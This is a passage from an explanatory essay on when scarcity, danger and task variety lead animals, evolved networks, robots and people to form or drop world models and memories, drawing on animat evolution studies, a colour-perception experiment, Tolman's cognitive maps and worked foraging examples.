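Suppose p is 0.25, F is 2, M is 10, and both error rates are 10%. The left side is 1.35 − 0.25 = 1.10, so touch is worth having if it uses less than that. If predators become deadlier and M rises to 70, the left side falls to −0.40, and the jellyfish does better to flee constantly and ignore touch. But if its sense of touch already misses only 1% of predators, the left side is still about 1.18 when M is 70. In the model, natural selection would then improve the sense further. The same increase in danger can therefore eliminate or encourage the use of information, depending on how good the animal's senses already are.

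Food shortages could work in the same way. If missing one meal would be fatal, a robot with poor sensors might do best to guard a single reliable food patch, even if it could learn something by exploring elsewhere.

Richens and colleagues question whether we need ecological explanations for planning, imagination and reasoning about uncertainty. Competence at many multi-step goals requires a transition model, and such a model can support all three abilities, so they suggest that ordinary goal-directed behaviour could explain how these abilities arose. They say their theorem might make two proposed causes unnecessary, social complexity and resource uncertainty, the second of which they attribute to Hills and colleagues.

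However, the theorem shows only what an animal must know if it is competent at such goals, not why it would need to be. A spider with a permanent supply of flies has little use for long plans, while an animal whose food keeps moving may need them every day. Richens and colleagues also suggest that the risk of death, which is itself a feature of the environment, might force an animal to succeed without repeated attempts.

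### Networks that evolved to catch blocks

Two studies measured what happens inside small networks as they evolve. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012), a simulated agent moved along the bottom of a 20 × 20 grid while blocks fell diagonally towards it. It had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Its four sensors had a gap in the middle, so one reading usually couldn't identify a block, and no single reading showed which way it was moving.

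The researchers measured representation as

R = I(E; M | S),

the information that the network's internal state M carries about the environment E, beyond what its sensors S currently show. For example, suppose the sensors are blank and the block is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the network's memory always records the correct side, R is one bit. A camera's stored image would score zero, because the camera's sensors fully determine it.

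Marstaller and colleagues evolved networks of logic gates and more conventional neural networks for 10,000 generations, with 200 separate runs for each type. Selection depended on a single score, the number of correct decisions about 80 blocks. R increased in both types, and the networks encoded where things had been two steps earlier better than where they were now. This is probably because it takes at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving.

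Logic-gate networks with higher R at the end of the runs tended to have better scores (a rank correlation of 0.55), but R and score were not significantly related among the neural networks. The study shows that representation can increase as a network adapts, but because it used only one task, it does not show that harder tasks require more representation.

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) varied the task in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity*. They evolved networks with two sensors, four hidden units and two motors, in 50 runs of 60,000 generations for each task. They counted each network's *concepts*. A concept is a unit or group of units whose state constrains the network's past and future states in a way that its parts don't separately.

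| Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Average final score | Best score with one hidden unit | Correlation between concepts and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | Size 3 | 94% | 92% | 0.38 |
| Size 1 | Size 2 | 94% | 75% | 0.55 |
| Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 83% | 78% | 0.47 |
| Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | 80% | 77% | 0.71 |

In the first task, only a large block can cover both sensors at once, so a network can sometimes tell large blocks from small ones immediately. In the last task, a network has to combine sensor readings from at least three moments. Networks evolved significantly more concepts in the last task than in the first, even though they performed worse. Their units also depended on each other more. In the first task, 7 of the 13 networks with perfect scores had no feedback between different units, but in the last task every network that scored above 90% had such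 feedback.

Albantakis and colleagues then repeated the first task with one sensor disabled. The networks evolved about as many concepts as in the hardest task, although the world hadn't changed. Sensors are part of the agent, so this is an exception to the idea that internal scarcity narrows a world model. An agent that can't see something now may have to remember it, as the blind navigation agents did. Noisy sensors had a weaker effect. When each reading had a 1% chance of error, only the 20 networks that coped best had more concepts than usual.

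The limit of four hidden units also mattered. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a network with enough units and time could solve any of these tasks without feedback between units. Evolution apparently favoured interconnected networks partly because they could do more with so few units.

Neither study is strong evidence about breadth. Concepts describe how a network's parts affect one another, and a network could have many concepts while tracking only a few features of the world. Marstaller and colleagues did measure information about the world, but only about features that helped with the task, namely whether a block was in view and its side, size and direction. If the blocks had also varied in colour, the researchers could have tested whether the networks encoded a feature that didn't help.

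### When memory has a price

Consider again the robot that surveys a patch in the morning, learns its job in the afternoon, and earns 0.5 if it stays put. Now suppose it also pays a price for each yes-or-no entry it keeps in memory. The best choice of entries depends on the price and on the range of jobs:

| Price per entry | What to remember if the job is always food | What to remember if all four jobs are equally likely |
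|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Food | All four features |
| 0.08 | Food | Whether the patch has at least three of the four features |
| 0.12 | Food | Nothing |

The robot that always fetches food gains 0.25 from remembering whether there is food. It gains nothing from any other entry, so even a tiny penalty for storing one is enough to remove it.

For the robot with four jobs, each feature matters a quarter of the time, so remembering one is worth only 0.0625, less than the 0.08 penalty for remembering it. Remembering whether a patch has at least three of the four features is worth about 0.094, because a patch that does has an 80% chance of having the one the job requires. So this robot keeps a rough memory of all four features instead of the food robot's precise memory of one.

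When memory is scarce, a robot with more varied jobs can therefore store less. Wentworth's theorem covers the opposite case, in which memory is plentiful enough that the agent saves storage only where this doesn't reduce its reward, and so keeps the full posterior.

Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, found signs that human vision saves resources in a similar way. People saw 49 circles in four colours for half a second, then chose the most common colour from two or four options. An earlier experiment by Yeon and Rahnev had suggested that people retain only the colour that seems most common. But there the most common colour was always one of the options, so people had little reason to retain anything else.

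Lee and colleagues varied the task across three experiments, each with 30 people. They then compared three models, in which people retained the top colour, the top two colours, or the relative amounts of all four.

The first experiment included added questions that left out the most common colour. No model fitted clearly better than the others. In the second, the four colours had 20, 17, 9 and 3 circles, so someone who retained the two most common colours had to guess only when the options were the two rarest. The model with two colours fitted best. On the questions that always included the most common colour, it was about 54 times as likely as the model with one colour and 13 times as likely as the model with all four.

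In the third experiment, half the questions were about the two rarest colours. The model with all four colours was now almost a million times as likely as the model with two. People can therefore retain more than earlier results suggested, and seem to do so when the task requires it.

The third experiment also used different people and different numbers of circles, so the questions may not be the only reason for the change. The second experiment gave a hint that people can keep simplifying after the conditions that made it sensible have changed. Some people in that experiment first answered questions that always included the top colour. On the harder questions that followed, the model with all four colours fitted their answers much worse than the model with two. For people who began with the harder questions, the two models fitted about equally well.

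### When the need is urgent

In his 1948 paper on cognitive maps, Tolman distinguished *strip maps*, which cover little more than one route to a goal, from comprehensive maps of the surroundings. Either will get a rat to its food as long as nothing changes. If someone blocks the route or starts the rat somewhere else, only the comprehensive map helps. Tolman thought that repeating one route too often or needing something too strongly could lead to strip maps.

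Repetition could have this effect because, as Suau explains, an agent with a fixed route stops meeting the situations in which other facts matter. The evidence about strong need is less clear, because habit could also explain why the thirsty rats didn't go to the food once they were hungry.

Research on people has had mixed results. In 2012 Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir reported that scarcity makes people concentrate on the problem in front of them and neglect other problems. In one of their experiments, people had either plenty of time or very little to play a quiz, and some could preview the next question. The preview helped only those with plenty of time.

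Another experiment from the same paper found that people became mentally tired after playing a game with few guesses. A replication project led by Colin Camerer repeated the experiment in 2018 and didn't find this effect. In 2021 O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies from the wider literature on scarcity, some of which clearly replicated while others clearly failed. Even the studies that replicated mostly concern what people attend to or choose, and someone who ignores a fact under pressure may still know it.

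### One abundant patch or many failing ones

Suppose the robot has found a patch that never runs out of food. It can gather there forever without knowing anything about the other patches. It will also learn little about them, because it never visits them.

Now suppose each patch fails after a day, so the robot has to find a new one every morning. Half the patches are wet. Food is present on 40% of the wet patches and 10% of the dry ones, or 25% overall. A robot that searches at random needs 4 visits on average to find food, while one that remembers which patches are wet and visits only those needs 2.5. Remembering which patches are wet made no difference when food was abundant, but it now saves the robot an average of 1.5 visits a day.

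If remembering the wet patches uses a tenth as much energy per day as a visit, the robot should remember them only if patches fail more often than about once every 15 days. If food were equally likely on wet and dry patches, remembering water would never help, however rare food became.

The robot also has to learn which patches are wet. If a survey uses as much charge as 30 visits, the robot has to search for 20 days before the survey has saved as much charge as it used. A robot with enough charge for only three visits can't do a survey and has to start searching without one. Its need for food would make the knowledge very useful, but also prevents it from doing the survey.

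Urgency has the opposite effect if the robot made the survey earlier, when it had charge to spare. With three visits left, it has a 78% chance of finding food if it remembers the wet patches and 58% if it doesn't. The robot therefore benefits most when food is scarce enough to make a map worth having, but there are periods of plenty in which to make one.
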